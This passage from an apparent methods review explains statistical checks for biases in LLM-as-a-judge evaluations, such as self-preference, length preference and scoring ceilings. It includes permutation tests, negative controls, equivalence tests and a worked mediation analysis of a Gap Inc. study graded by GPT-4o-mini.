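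One judge cannot give strong evidence in this test. With ten authors, the judge's own model would come first 10% of the time even if authorship made no difference. The analyst can gain precision by testing all the judges together, comparing their real average self-preference with the average under every possible one-to-one assignment of judges to "own" models. Four judges and four authors have only 24 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%, while eight of each have 40,320 assignments.

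A negative control replaces part of the analysis with something that cannot have the bias. Human ratings are useful for this because people have no self-preference for a model's text. Suppose two people rate each response independently, and the analyst uses the first rating as the quality measure and the second in place of the judge's verdict. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the judge's model is one point better, the regression gives an estimate that the second rater favours that model by 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.40 points. This false bias shows how much noise in the quality measure distorts the estimate, although a shared human taste for the model's style would also contribute to it.

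A small or noisy study can miss a large bias, so an estimate near zero needs its own check. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) shows how to do this in a preregistered test of whether demographic bias in language models' decisions changes direction between rating applicants and ranking them. The interaction between format and group was +0.01, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in earlier work. The audit therefore relied on equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude every effect above a margin declared in advance. With an additional 12,000 applications, it bounded any penalty for rankings in hiring at 0.052 positions, below the margin of 0.067.

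Studies of self-preference seldom state such a margin. With the two judges that barely varied their scores excluded, Chae and colleagues' interval rules out an average bias of more than about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. Whether that is small enough to ignore depends on how close the competing models' scores are.

Researchers can also repeat an analysis under many reasonable choices. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared judges with human ratings under twelve combinations of prompt and rating scale, and reported its toxicity results with and without one unusual scale, from −3 to 3. The family preference that Awuni and colleagues reported remained positive in 72 alternative analyses. Such agreement shows that the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice. But all the versions use the same responses, so a fault such as the truncated answers would affect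 them all.

### A mediation analysis of graded documents

In their 2026 review, Frauen and colleagues describe adapting sensitivity analysis to LLM evaluation as a "largely open" problem. They also recommend sensitivity analysis and bounds for preference data, where some responses are more likely than others to reach an annotator.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more thorough applied analyses, though its treatment was a way of working rather than authorship. At the retailer Gap Inc., 194 pairs of employees each wrote a plan for adopting AI. All of them could use Microsoft Copilot, but half had to discuss the plan in a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini graded each plan on a 22-point rubric.

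Pairs who followed the protocol scored 4.96 points lower on average and wrote shorter plans (454 words instead of 740). A mediation analysis attributed −1.61 points to word count (95% interval −2.59 to −0.80) and −3.34 to everything else (−4.95 to −1.72). Word count accounted for 32.6% of the effect (interval 17.7% to 52.8%).

Farach and colleagues checked the result in four ways.

| Check | Possible problem | Result |
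|---|---|---|
| Oster's coefficient stability | Hidden variables related to the treatment and the score | They would have to be 3.67 times as important as word count under the usual assumption, but only 0.65 times under the strictest |
| Lee's trimming bounds | 26.8% of treated pairs produced no plan, against 4.1% of the others | Total effect between −7.01 and −3.34 |
| Break-even calculation | All treated pairs worked in the afternoon and all others in the morning | Time of day would have to lower scores by 0.81 standard deviations; earlier research suggests at most 0.30 |
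| Human ratings | The judge may grade the two groups differently | The judge was 4.9 points more generous on average, with no significant difference between groups |

They did not report an error-correlation analysis or an E-value, but their figures allow a rough version of the first. Adding word count to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from 0.173 to 0.370. The correlation between word count and score within groups, which is $\tilde\rho$, is therefore

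$$\sqrt{\frac{0.370 - 0.173}{1 - 0.173}} = 0.49.$$

The effect through word count would disappear at an error correlation of 0.49. The direct effect would disappear only at about −0.76, which would require a hidden variable that strongly lengthens plans while lowering their scores, or the reverse. By this measure, the direct effect is more robust to hidden confounding.

Neither figure accounts for confounders that the protocol itself caused. Many treated pairs could not connect to each other, and the time they lost could have made their plans both shorter and worse. Part of the −1.61 would then reflect missing content rather than the judge's preference for longer plans. The human ratings cannot rule this out. Only 61 documents, from this task and a second one, received complete ratings from two people, and finding no significant difference between groups in such a small sample is not evidence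 that the groups were equivalent.

The second task shows how a scoring ceiling can hide a difference between groups. Employees wrote individual responses to concerns about AI, and 68.1% of these received the maximum of 20 points. Average scores did not differ significantly between employees trained to treat AI as a "thought partner" and those with standard training (18.1 and 17.3, p = 0.223). However, 77.0% of the "thought partner" group had a perfect score, compared with 61.8% of the standard group (p = 0.022). Farach and colleagues chose the perfect-score threshold after seeing the data, and the difference was no longer significant when they lowered it to 17 points. Human raters gave the responses an average of 11.8, so a stricter judge might have left enough room on the scale to measure the difference directly.
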